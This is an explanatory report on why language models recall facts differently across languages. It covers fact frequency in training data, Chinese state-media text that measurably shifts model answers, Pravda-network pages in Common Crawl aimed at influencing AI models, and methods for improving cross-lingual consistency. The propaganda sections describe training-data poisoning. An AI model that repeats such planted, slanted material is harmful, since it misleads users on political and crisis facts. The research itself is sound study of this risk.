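Common Crawl has been trying to widen its coverage since October 2024 by collecting addresses of pages in languages other than English. Vaughan, an engineer there, reported that 67 people had helped add more than 4,700 addresses. This can add pages the crawler missed, but it can't make up for a lack of writing in a language.

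Before training on a web crawl, developers remove duplicates and pages they consider low-quality, so a language's share of the final training set can be larger or smaller than its share of the crawl.

### Frequent facts and rare facts

How often the training text mentions a particular fact is a much better guide to whether a model will know it than the language's total share of that text. Researchers can count the mentions only if the text is public, so *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) uses OLMo-7B, a small model with open training data. The paper tests the model in 12 languages on 1,197 facts, such as a country's capital or a person's place of birth. It estimates how often the text states each fact by counting the documents that contain both names, for example "France" and "Paris".

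The more documents mentioned a fact, the more likely OLMo was to recall it. Across all languages, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of recall was 0.93. Because the relationship is logarithmic, going from 10 to 100 documents goes with about the same gain in recall as going from 100 to 1,000. The trend also held within individual languages, so the correlation does not only reflect English having both more text and better answers.

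| Prompt language | Facts tested | Facts recalled | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 914 | 747 | 82% |
| French | 943 | 570 | 60% |
| Turkish | 1,057 | 396 | 37% |
| Russian | 1,084 | 336 | 31% |
| Ukrainian | 1,081 | 241 | 22% |
| Arabic | 1,197 | 210 | 18% |

The table leaves out facts whose names are spelled the same in another of the 12 languages, because a count of documents containing "France" and "Paris" includes both French and English ones.

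Longer training on the same text did little to close the gap. OLmo reached about 80% accuracy in English after an eighth of its training and barely improved afterwards. Its accuracy in Arabic, Japanese and Korean stopped improving much earlier, at a far lower level, while its accuracy in French and Spanish continued to rise.

Most of the facts appeared rarely or never in Arabic documents, yet OLMo still recalled 210 of them. Liu and colleagues attribute most of these cases to transfer from English, in which the model learns a fact from English text and can then use it in another language. As evidence, they found that the model's internal representations of a question in the two languages were more alike for rare facts it recalled than for those it missed.

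Many facts that OLMo recalled in English did not transfer to other languages. Transfer worked best for relations with few possible answers, such as which continent a country belongs to, and some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. Transfer was broader for languages written in the Latin alphabet, probably because many names look similar to their English forms, as with the Catalan "Bulgària".

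Some of the transfer to Ukrainian seems to have come from Russian, which uses mostly the same alphabet. If this also happens in larger models, Russian text could influence their answers in Ukrainian, although Liu and colleagues tested only uncontroversial facts.

The study covers one small model trained mostly on English. Liu and colleagues also counted facts in existing text instead of adding or removing them, so they could not prove that frequency caused the better recall. Frequent facts may be easier to recall for other reasons, such as appearing in many different contexts, as a capital city does.

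### A town that only local reporters write about

Suppose that before the strike on Qasr Halim, 30 Arabic articles had named the head of its council and no English ones had. Only 18 of the 914 English facts in OLMo's test appeared in fewer than 108 documents. The model recalled 7 of those 18 (39%), compared with 83% of the facts that appeared more often. Eighteen facts are too few for a reliable rate, but OLMo did poorly on rarely mentioned facts even in English, its best language.

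Transfer from English can't help with the council head, because there is no English text to learn from. Guessing won't help either, since there are too many possible names. A model might get Qasr Halim's country right but its council head wrong, so someone who tested it only on the country would overestimate how reliable it is about the town.

Salma would gain little by asking in English, because the town has little coverage in any language. The poor answer reflects a regional gap. A question about the country's defence minister could reveal a language gap instead. Thousands of English reports may name him, so a model could give his name correctly in English but fail to in Arabic.

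More Arabic text wouldn't necessarily help a model answer questions about the council head. A million new pages about football would raise Arabic's share of the training data without mentioning him. A few hundred pages from the town's council and newspaper might help more.

Larger models probably recall rarer facts than OLMo does, but no model can recall a name its training text never mentions. GPT-3.5's denials of little-reported airstrikes are consistent with this.

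### Chinese state media in the training text

A model can give one-sided answers even about a well-documented subject if one institution shaped much of the writing about it. Chupilkin suspected that each side's wartime messages about Ukraine had this effect, but did not trace them in the training text. Waight, Yang and colleagues did this kind of tracing for China in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026).

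Researchers searched the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training set made from Common Crawl, for wording similar to that of state-coordinated articles. They used about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the Chinese government and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. A document counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of these articles.

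About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. For football and the weather, the share was close to the overall rate. A model therefore draws on text with far more official wording when asked about a party congress than when asked about a football match.

Most matching documents shared only some passages with a state article, and some of the overlap came from standard official phrases. Two research assistants checked pairs just above the similarity threshold. One judged that 86% involved copying, and the other judged that 95% did. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would have left most of the matching text in place.

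Waight and colleagues note that the matches outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. That comparison favours the matches, because it counts them by copied wording but counts Wikipedia pages by web address. When they searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, the ratio was 12 to 1.

Unlike CulturaX, the training sets behind ChatGPT and Claude are not public, so the researchers tested whether commercial models had been trained on the same material. They selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state-coordinated articles and gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web text.

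The state phrases were very probably in the models' training data. Official Chinese is formulaic, so a model might complete a phrase that it wasn't trained on, but by a standard statistical measure the state phrases were less predictable than the ordinary ones. Memorising the phrases doesn't necessarily mean that the models' answers changed as a result.

### Training a model on scripted news

To test for such a change, Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an open model that had been trained on very little Chinese, and further trained copies of it on different Chinese texts. One copy was trained on scripted news, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled media on similar topics and from the same years, and a third on general web documents that did not match the state-coordinated articles. The researchers then asked the models 144 political questions about China and used GPT-4o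 to judge whether each copy's answer was more favourable to the government than the original model's.

After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government in almost 80% of comparisons, where 50% would have meant no change. An answer could count as more favourable by being slightly less critical, so the figure doesn't mean that 80% of the answers praised the government.

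The answers to one question, translated from Chinese, show how large the change could be after 64,000 documents.

| Further training | Is China an autocracy? |
|---|---|
| None | Yes. The central government holds the power. |
| General web documents | Yes. The Communist Party leads the government. |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | No. China has a hybrid system. |
| Scripted news | No. China is a democracy. |

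The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but less so. Since the unscripted news covered similar topics, the stronger effect of the scripted articles probably came from their content and wording. The smaller effect of general web text is harder to interpret, because people may write more favourably about China in Chinese for many reasons. Censorship also removes critical pages, and a search for official wording can't detect what is missing.

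The effect was strongest in Chinese but spread to other languages, especially Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese. A government's media could therefore influence answers in a language its population doesn't speak.

This experiment establishes cause and effect, but only for Llama. The researchers added the Chinese articles at the end of training, and the text a model is trained on last tends to influence it most. In a commercial model's training data, the same articles would be scattered among billions of other documents. The 80% figure shows that such text can change answers, but the effect on ChatGPT could be much smaller.

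### The same questions in Chinese and English

If state media had influenced commercial models, the models' answers about Chinese politics should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing which was which. The assistants chose the answer from the Chinese prompt as more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time for other questions, which is close to chance.

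The researchers used language models to judge a larger set of answers. In this set, the more capable models showed the bigger gap. The Chinese answer was more favourable in 84.0% of comparisons for GPT-4o, compared with 72.6% for GPT-3.5, and in 88.2% for Claude Opus, compared with 68.8% for Claude Sonnet. Some models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

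Researchers' questions can be more pointed than those of ordinary users, so Waight and colleagues repeated the test with 822 real ChatGPT prompts in Chinese that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, and with 130 questions from Chinese question-and-answer sites. They found the same pattern. In a sample of political requests to ChatGPT, half were for a piece of writing, often for school or work, so the slant could also end up in essays and reports.

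### Press freedom in 37 countries

China's media system is enormous, so its effect on training data might be exceptional. To test more widely, Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. They used 4,941 prompts to ask four models about each country's leaders and institutions, both in that language and in English. They then compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index.

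In countries with less press freedom, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable than those in English. In countries with the freest press, there was little difference, or the national-language answers were slightly more critical. Free media often publish unflattering news about their own government, which may explain the more critical answers.

The 70% rule makes it easier to link a language with one government's media, but it excludes languages that many countries share. Arabic isn't among the 37, so the result gives no direct evidence about answers on Gaza or Sudan. The sample includes Ukraine and Israel but not Russia.

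Countries with little press freedom also differ from freer ones in other ways. They may have less text online, or citizens who avoid criticism out of fear or habit. Waight and colleagues call the result correlational and address some of these objections with further checks. If models were simply more positive in certain languages, they should also be more favourable about other countries in those languages, but the pattern did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States and China. The original pattern mostly remained when they used Spanish or Chinese instead of English for comparison.

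These checks make a general difference in tone an unlikely explanation, but they can't separate the effect of state media from other influences that accompany it. For example, citizens may write favourably about their own government, but not about others, out of patriotism or fear. The evidence that state media contributes comes from the China studies, in which researchers traced text from newspapers to a training set and tested its effect on a model.

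### How far does the evidence reach?

None of the six studies shows whether the answers were factually wrong, since a favourable answer can also be true. NewsGuard did count false claims in Mandarin and English, but the chatbots it tested could search the web, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of training data.

For crisis information, the effect probably depends on the question. State media have a much stronger interest in who fired a missile and how many people it killed than in whether a side road is open. None of the six studies included questions about casualties, so this is an inference from what governments usually try to control.

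Companies could also have caused the gap between Chinese and English by training their models to handle political questions differently in each language. The memorised phrases don't rule this out, because they show only that the models saw state-coordinated text. Ownership matters in some cases. The researchers found that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 gave more favourable answers about China than GPT-4o for 99% of their prompts, in English as well as in Chinese.

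Waight and colleagues accept that each study on its own has other possible explanations, but argue that the influence of state media best fits all six results. This is persuasive evidence that an effect exists, because otherwise several separate coincidences would have to produce the same pattern. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect is in any commercial model. The explanation also doesn't require anyone to have intended the effect. Margaret Roberts, one of the researchers, told Rediff (*AI Chatbots Learn From State-Controlled Media*, 2026) that the results are not evidence that AI companies tried to please these governments, or that governments control their media with chatbots in mind.

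The models in the paper are old, partly because the paper spent almost a year and a half in review, as its authors explain in Good Authority. Messing, another of the researchers, has since repeated the main tests on current models. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and how favourable answers were in the national language, relative to English, was −0.89. Every current model he tested was still more favourable about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The newer models also completed far more of the state phrases, but this doesn't necessarily mean that state media now make up more of their training data, because larger models memorise more text of every kind.

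Developers could translate every question into English before the model answers it, but Waight and colleagues point out that this would hide the gap while leaving the influence on the model. A general test of neutrality can also miss the gap. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic has reported a score of 94% for political even-handedness on its own evaluation, but an overall score doesn't show whether a model treats the same government differently in two languages.

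The same mechanism may also give models useful information. In a small additional test of vaccination schedules, Waight and colleagues found signs that public-health bodies influence models' answers, particularly when a language is spoken mainly in one country. A health ministry that publishes clear advice in its own language before an epidemic could therefore improve what chatbots tell people during one.

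### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

Chinese state media write mainly for human readers, but the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, publishes millions of articles that few people read. Many researchers believe that the network aims to influence AI models. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council in Washington, searched Common Crawl for the network's articles. It found 37 from the English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

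That is a steep rise, but 40,000 pages are a tiny fraction of an archive with billions. A developer who downloads Common Crawl will receive these pages, but their presence in the archive doesn't show that they pass the developer's filters, that a model learns from them, or that its answers change.

DFRLab could not test the later steps for Pravda itself because the training data of the largest suitable open model it could find, Llama 3.1 405B, ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. DFRLab instead gave the model the opening of a January 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT, which repeated the false story about American bioweapons laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times, and Llama continued it almost word for word.

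The model's training data evidently included the article, and perhaps copies of it from other sites. But continuing a text is a different task from answering a question. If asked directly about the laboratories, the same model might respond that the story is false, because its training data may also have included articles that debunk it.

Common Crawl had also archived nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the Russian influence operation Doppelgänger, but the researchers could not get Llama to reproduce any of its articles. DFRLab concludes that a page's presence in the archive doesn't guarantee that a model was trained on it. That is true, but the test can't show that Meta filtered the pages out. Models memorise only a small part of their training data, so Llama could have been trained on these pages and still failed to reproduce them.

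Technical accidents also affect what text ends up in the training data. Many pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public-relations firms, load their text with a script that the web archive Common Crawl doesn't run, so the archive saved those pages empty. Press releases on the same network appeared on simpler pages, and Llama could reproduce one from a Chinese state broadcaster almost word for word.

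Counts of such pages also depend on how researchers identify them. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched Common Crawl for 306 domains he associated with the network and found almost two million documents from 2024 alone, but he classified only about 2.7% of them as clear propaganda. About a third were in Ukrainian and another third in Slovak. Ukraine and Slovakia each have a genuine newspaper called Pravda, so the search may have included ordinary journalism. That would also explain why he found more of these documents in the high-quality part of a filtered training set than in the low-quality part.

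Propaganda can also reach an answer through live search without entering the training data, as GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) describes.

DFRLab's count of 40,000 Pravda pages covers only English, a language with an enormous amount of other text. The same number of pages in Amharic would equal more than 40% of the Amharic pages in one monthly crawl, although the comparison is rough because the Pravda pages accumulated over many months. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a great deal, repeats the same wording, and uses a language that has little other text and is spoken mainly in one country. A government that controls the press in such a country could meet all these conditions without trying to influence a chatbot.

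## Why can a model recall a fact in one language and miss it in another?

A model can learn a fact in training and still fail to give it when asked in another language. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly gives 1992 as the founding year of the Indian organisation Kreeda Bharti when asked in Hindi, but often gives a wrong year when asked in Hebrew.

Researchers have proposed two explanations. The first is that the model may store the fact in a form that only Hindi questions can retrieve, or lose it while converting between languages. The second is that it may favour 1992 in both languages but give that answer less reliably in Hebrew. Recent experiments suggest that this unreliability accounts for much of the gap, and that the problem often starts with a name in an unfamiliar script.

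These experiments tested parametric knowledge, which is what a model learned in training, so the models had no web access. Chatbots use this knowledge for background, and those that run offline rely on it entirely.

### Facts from a single Wikipedia

To test whether a model can carry a fact from one language to another, researchers need facts that probably appeared in its training data in only one language. Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025), in *ECLEKTIC*, took such facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of twelve languages. One question in their test, ECLeKTic, asks who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films. The answer is Tobias Meister, who has an article only in the German Wikipedia, so German is the source language of this fact and the other eleven are target languages.

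Gemini wrote a question and an answer from the opening sentences of each article. Human annotators removed general-knowledge questions and added context that foreign readers would need, for example by changing "Survivor" to "the Israeli version of Survivor". They also checked the machine translations. The test has 384 questions, each in all twelve languages.

Goldman and colleagues report two scores. Overall success is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly both in the source language and in the language of the test. The transfer score considers only the questions that the model gets right in the source language, and gives the share of those that it also gets right in the other language:

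transfer score = correct in both languages ÷ correct in the source language

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 Hindi facts right in Hindi, and 39 of those 60 also right in Hebrew. Its overall success is 39% (39 of 100), but its transfer score is 65% (39 of 60). A weak model that recalls very few facts could still get a high transfer score by recalling them in every language, so neither score is enough by itself.

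Gemini 2.0 Pro had the highest overall success, at 41.6%, with a transfer score of 65%. GPT-4o had the highest transfer score, at 67%. Even the best models of early 2025 thus failed to recall in other languages about a third of the facts they could recall in the source language. Larger versions of Qwen 2.5 recalled more facts in the source language, but a model five times the size of the 14-billion-parameter version had a transfer score only about seven points higher.

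The writing system made a large difference. Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer score was 100% from German to Indonesian and 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese. Indonesian is unrelated to German, but both use the Latin alphabet. There were only 16 German questions, so the 100% is partly luck, but transfer was high among all seven Latin-alphabet languages.

The test assumes that a fact missing from a language's Wikipedia is also rare in the rest of that language's training text. This won't always be true. If French newspapers have written about Tobias Meister, a model may have learned about him in French, and its correct French answer would wrongly count as transfer. The tested facts are also obscure, and models are poor at recalling rarely mentioned facts in any language. But a second version of the test, based on widely read articles, gave similar transfer scores.

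The main problem is recall rather than comprehension. When Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the relevant passage in the source language and asked the question in the target language, overall success rose from 34.5% to 94.3%. The model could read a Hindi passage and answer in Hebrew, but without the passage it could not reliably retrieve the fact from its own memory.

### Separate stores, or losses in conversion

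*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) provides evidence against the simplest explanation, that a model keeps a strictly separate store of facts for each language. The study examined two models built from thousands of small components, called experts, only a few of which are active at a time. One of the models, GLM-4.5-Air, answered 202 of 383 ECLeKTic questions correctly in some languages and wrongly in others, and answered only 9 correctly in every language.

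For each such question, the researchers looked for experts that were more active in languages where the model answered correctly than in those where it failed. They switched off these experts, about 20 out of 6,000, and asked again. In more than 40% of cases, the model no longer gave the right answer. The same few experts had helped to produce the answer in several languages, and such experts would be hard to find if each language had its own store of facts. In the remaining cases, the model still answered correctly, perhaps because it stores the fact in more than one place.

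A more plausible explanation is that the model fails when converting between languages. Many researchers think that a model trained mostly on English converts a question into an internal form that resembles English, finds the answer in that form, and then converts the answer into the language of the question. The model could fail at either conversion.

A model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can look for such failures by calculating which words each layer favours. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) describes a Spanish question whose answer is London. The model had found the answer, since its later layers ranked the English word "London" high, but it never ranked the Spanish "Londres" high enough to produce it.

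When a model fails to connect a question to a fact it has learned, the problem typically involves names. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 12 models could translate the names in 2,619 facts between 17 languages and, separately, whether they could recall the facts. When a model could translate neither of the two names in a fact, it recalled that fact correctly in both languages less than 10% of the time. Translating a name did not guarantee recall, since the largest Gemma model could translate at least one name in almost every fact but recalled only 64% of the facts in both languages.

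The researchers added English names to the questions, for example by putting "France" in brackets after the Japanese name in a Japanese question about the country's capital. This raised accuracy from 73% to 76% in the largest Gemma model and from 43% to 56% in the largest OLMo model, which was trained mainly on English. The OLMo model evidently had many of the facts but could not recall them from the Japanese, Arabic or Russian form of a name.

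*Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* (Ai, Ihsani and Kan, 2025) replaced a name in an English sentence with its Arabic or Tamil form and compared the models' predictions layer by layer. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the predictions for the two forms grew more alike from the middle layers onwards, but this convergence hit a bottleneck in the last layer. This suggests that the model connects the two names internally but doesn't always use that connection in its answer. The models in this study are small and old by current standards.

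### The same answer, but more scattered

In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) studied models' answers instead of their layers. Response variance is how much a model's answers differ when someone repeats the same question. If Gemini could not recall the founding year of Kreeda Bharti when asked in Hebrew, its guesses might fall anywhere from 1500 BC to 2024. If it could recall the year but with less confidence, its answers would scatter around 1992. The hundred answers the researchers collected in several languages scattered around 1992, which fits the second explanation.

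Their mathematical model of this has three steps.

1. In the source language, the model gives every possible answer a score. Write the list of scores as z_s, scaled to a standard length, and multiply it by a positive number α_s. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number *e* (about 2.72) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. The model draws its answer at random from the probabilities softmax(α_s z_s).

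2. In the target language, one of two things happens. The model may use the same scores with a smaller multiplier, α_t, so that it draws from softmax(α_t z_s). The favourite answer stays the same, but the distribution is flatter and other answers become more likely. Or the model may use a different list of scores, z_b, whose highest score belongs to another answer.

3. The share of questions on which the favourite answer stays the same is called π. If π is near 1, flatter distributions are the usual pattern. If it is near 0, the model usually has a different favourite in the target language.

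Suppose there were only three possible answers to the question about Kreeda Bharti. The scores below are invented and already include the multiplier.

| Question in | Scores | 1992 | 1990 | 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4, 2, 1 | 84% | 11% | 4% |
| Hebrew, flatter | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 48% | 29% | 23% |
| Hebrew, different favourite | 1, 2, 4 | 4% | 11% | 84% |

With the flatter distribution, someone who asks once in Hebrew will get a wrong year slightly more than half the time, although 1992 is still the most likely answer. Asking a hundred times and taking the most common answer would almost always give 1992. But if the most likely answer in Hebrew were 1982, which is wrong, repetition would only make that result more certain.

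Piratla and colleagues prove this in general. As the variance of the answers falls, the chance that a model gives the same answer in the source and target languages rises if its most likely answer is the same in both, and falls towards zero if it isn't. Repeated sampling can therefore show which case is more common.

The mathematics also links confidence in the two languages. Let P_s be the probability of the favourite answer in the source language and P_t its probability in the target language. If the favourite is the same, then

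P_t ≥ 1 ÷ (1 + (m − 1)^(1−γ) × ((1 − P_s) ÷ P_s)^γ)

where *m* is the number of possible answers and γ is α_t divided by α_s. In the example, *m* is 3, γ is one quarter and P_s is 84%, so the Hebrew probability must be at least 48%. If the Hindi probability rose to 99%, the Hebrew one would have to be at least 65%. A model that is very sure of a fact in one language should therefore also be fairly sure of it in another.

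This guarantee weakens when many answers are possible. With 1,000 possible answers and the other numbers unchanged, a 99% probability in Hindi guarantees only about 2% in Hebrew, so measurement is needed to tell whether confidence carries over to open questions. Piratla and colleagues tested this with questions that ask for a year and found that answers in two languages agreed more often when the model was more confident in the source language.

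### Ten answers instead of one

The researchers sampled ten answers to each question from five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The difference between the source and target languages steadily shrank as they averaged over more answers. They estimate π at about 0.9 on ECLeKTic and about 0.95 on a multiple-choice exam that mixes languages within a question. Some exceptions came from translation errors, such as a Chinese version that turned a festival called "Rock Basement" into "Rock Cellar".

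A π of 0.9 is a share of all questions, including those that a model gets right in both languages, so it does not mean that variance causes 90% of the errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 59.9% of ECLeKTic correctly in the source language and 49.0% in the target languages, a gap of about 11 points. If its most frequent answer differed between languages on the remaining 10% of questions, those questions alone could in principle account for most of that gap.

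The questions that ask for a year give better evidence, because a program can grade the answers without another AI model's judgement. When the researchers combined ten answers per question, accuracy in the target languages rose, and in three of four models it no longer differed significantly from accuracy in the source language. If most of the gap had come from models favouring different answers in different languages, it should have remained after the averaging.

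One result fits the softmax model less well. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word, and at zero the model always picks the likeliest one. When asked what year Kreeda Bharti was founded, Gemini gave answers that averaged 1991.7 at the normal temperature. At zero it answered 1986 every time, although the softmax model predicts the most likely answer, 1992. Piratla and colleagues suspect that always taking the likeliest next word skews the answer as the model writes it. A developer therefore can't remove the variance simply by turning down the randomness.

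The researchers also showed each model the question together with up to five translations of it and asked for a single answer. They left out translations in the source language's script to avoid giving away the original wording.

| Overall success on ECLeKTic (%) | Question alone | With five translations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.3 | 55.6 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 54.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.2 | 45.3 |
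| GPT-5 mini | 29.0 | 32.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.7 | 35.7 |

Piratla and colleagues call these figures transfer scores, but they correspond to what Goldman and colleagues call overall success. Goldman's transfer score is overall success divided by accuracy in the source language. It rose from about 67% to 79% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from about 54% to 69% for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek also became more accurate in the source language, so part of its improvement came from better recall in general.

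Translations did not help everywhere. When the facts came from Hebrew and Indonesian articles and the questions were also in these languages, GPT-5's overall success fell with translations from 46.6% to 31.0%, and GPT-5 mini's fell from 26.8% to 14.6%. This result covers only about 60 facts, but the drops are large and give reason to doubt that extra translations would help people who ask about local facts in less widely used languages.

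Even where the method works, the reason is uncertain. Several translations may make the model's answers more consistent, as the variance explanation predicts. But they also give the model several spellings of the same name, one of which it may recognise.

### The trouble with names

To test the effect of names separately, Piratla and colleagues translated each question but kept the names in their original form, so a Hebrew question about Kreeda Bharti would contain the name in Hindi script. This closed 60–70% of the gap between source and target languages in Gemini 2.0 models, and the remaining gap was no longer statistically significant. The names were evidently a much greater obstacle than the rest of the question.

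Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn found in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026) that, across ECLeKTic and a similar test, whether two languages share a script predicted failures to carry a fact from one to the other better than the languages themselves or their families did. Giving the models the names in the source language helped most with questions that crossed from one script to another.

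*Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model misreading a name when it switches languages. A question in Japanese asked which company had built the Preconsa district. When the researchers made the model work through English, it converted the Japanese spelling to "Prikon" and found nothing about such a place. When it could choose a language, it picked Spanish, restored the name to "Preconsa" and gave the right company.

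Qasr Halim could cause the same problem because it has several spellings in Latin script. For a village that appears in only a few reports, an unfamiliar spelling could matter more than the language of the rest of the question.

Models can recognise some names in forms they have rarely or never met. One question in the ECLeKTic benchmark, taken from a Hindi article, is which body part of the Goddess fell at Pavagadh. A model answered it correctly in almost every language, although the researchers found the name on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean. More generally, the number of languages in which a name appeared was a poor guide to the number in which the model answered correctly. It is still unclear why models recognise some names across languages and not others.

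### Which explanation fits better?

The two explanations can both be true, because variance describes the pattern of the answers and conversion describes where the process goes wrong. If a model only partly recognises a name, it may still favour the right answer but give other answers more weight than it otherwise would. This failure of conversion would look like variance.

Diskind and colleagues provide the most useful comparison. They asked ECLeKTic questions in target languages, sometimes with repeated attempts and sometimes through another language.

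| How the model answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| Directly, in the language of the question | 38.4% |
| Reasoning first, in the language of the question | 44.6% |
| The same, thirteen attempts combined | 50.6% |
| Reasoning once, through English | 47.6% |
| Reasoning once, through a language the model chose | 53.1% |
| The same, thirteen attempts combined | 59.3% |

Repetition in the same language raised accuracy from 44.6% to 50.6%, which supports the variance explanation. At least one of the thirteen attempts was correct on 71.6% of the questions. Some of those correct answers will have been lucky guesses, but the model could evidently recall many of the facts in the target language some of the time.

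Yet a single attempt through a well-chosen language did slightly better than thirteen in the language of the question. If random scatter alone caused the misses, thirteen attempts should have beaten one. Changing the language apparently helps the model recall facts that it recalls too rarely over repeated attempts, as the conversion explanation predicts.

Strictly separate stores for each language are therefore unlikely to explain why models miss most of these facts. The evidence fits a shared memory from which models retrieve facts less reliably for some questions than for others, especially when a name appears in another script. Someone who asks once can still get a wrong answer even when the model's replies centre on the right one, and a single reply does not show how much other replies would vary.

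All twelve languages in ECLeKTic are also well represented in training data. Piratla and colleagues caution that their analysis may not apply to languages a model has hardly seen, so it is weak evidence about Tigrinya or Fur. In such languages a model may misunderstand the whole question, and repeating it wouldn't help. However, Bandarkar and colleagues found in their work on experts that answers vary significantly more from run to run in lower-resource languages.

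Nobody yet knows what causes the variance. Piratla and colleagues raise the possibility, which they haven't tested, that training texts in different languages contradict each other and that models adapt by spreading their probability over several answers.

### Training a model for consistency

Further training might make facts a model already holds easier to recall. Von Rad and colleagues built a set of 58,807 facts in 12 languages, including Arabic and Swahili, and used it to compare four training methods on two seven-billion-parameter models. The models were OLMo 2, which was trained mainly on English, and Qwen 2.5, which is more multilingual.

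The simplest method trains the model on the correct answer in each language separately. A second, DCO, aligns the probabilities the model gives the possible answers across languages. CM-Align uses the model's English behaviour as a guide for the other languages. The researchers' own method, a version of GRPO, has the model answer the same question in all twelve languages. It rewards each correct answer, penalises answers that aren't among the options, and adds a bonus if all twelve are correct.

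| Change after training (percentage points) | Free recall, OLMo | Free recall, Qwen | Correct in every language, OLMo | Correct in every language, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Before training* | *24.6%* | *47.7%* | *1.7%* | *5.3%* |
| Separate correct answers | +1.3 | +2.8 | +0.1 | +3.4 |
| DCO | +6.3 | −0.6 | +4.7 | +6.5 |
| CM-Align | +11.8 | +5.6 | +2.6 | +1.6 |
| GRPO version | +8.4 | +9.4 | +0.2 | +2.4 |

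Free recall means producing an answer without a list of options, while the last two columns come from multiple-choice questions. No method was best at everything. English was a good guide for OLMo, whose strongest language is English, but a weaker one for Qwen. DCO made multiple-choice answers the most consistent but did not improve Qwen's free recall, which is closer to what a chatbot's users need. Even after the most successful training, Qwen answered only about 12% of the facts correctly in all twelve languages.

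The GRPO version helped OLMo most in the languages where it had been weakest. Free recall rose from 7.9% to 20.7% in Arabic and from 8.1% to 16.8% in Japanese. It also improved in most of the ten languages left out of the training, but fell two points in Greek.

Training with CM-Align lowered Qwen's score on a harder exam of general knowledge by 2.0 points in high-resource languages and 3.2 in low-resource ones. The GRPO version lowered it by 0.6 and 2.1 points, respectively. Training both models first on translated talks reduced their free recall.

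Von Rad and colleagues also warn that training a model for consistency can make it consistently wrong. Someone who gets 14 deaths in Arabic and 5 in English has a reason to check further. A model trained for consistency might give the same wrong figure in both languages, leaving no discrepancy to notice. The reward for correct answers reduces this danger, but only for facts the trainers can verify.

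Training can also address spelling. Bandarkar and colleagues narrowed the gap between scripts by training two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, to work through how a name might be written in another script. For place names, this may work better than training on a fixed list of facts, because the model could apply the method to names not in the training examples.

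### Steering at answer time

Steering changes a model's answers without retraining it. In *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, Manev (2026) tried to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions as it would answer them in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. Many of the questions, such as those about the nationality of a person with two passports, have more than one valid answer.

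The least invasive method was to tell the model to take the perspective of someone from the country in question. Another method, activation steering, added a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal calculations to push it towards the other language's answers. Both brought the English answers closer to the target in eight of nine comparisons.

Activation steering also damaged answers that needed no correction. In one Bulgarian setting, it made answers worse for 182 ordinary subjects and better for only 36. The written instruction was only a sentence long and barely changed ordinary answers. Small trained add-ons to the model were even safer, but Manev found that the instruction best balanced effect and safety.

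The experiment covers one model and starts from English, whereas most people affected by the language gap need a technique that starts from another language. It also aims to reproduce the answers the model gives in another language, whether or not they are more accurate. This is harmless for a question about dual nationality, but for a question about who attacked a market, it could carry a slanted account from one language into another.

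### Searching memory through several languages

The best result in the comparison by Diskind and colleagues came from a change to the prompt, without retraining. The prompt, written in the language of the question, told the model to name the language most likely to contain the information, translate the question into that language, answer it and translate the answer back.

One question, in Italian, asked where the Argentine lawyer Rubén Saúl Stiglitz earned his degree. The model named the University of Buenos Aires, the obvious guess for an Argentine lawyer, when it worked through English, but correctly named the National University of La Plata when it worked through Spanish. Overall, it answered 53.1% of questions correctly when it chose the language itself, compared with 51.0% when it was told the true source language.

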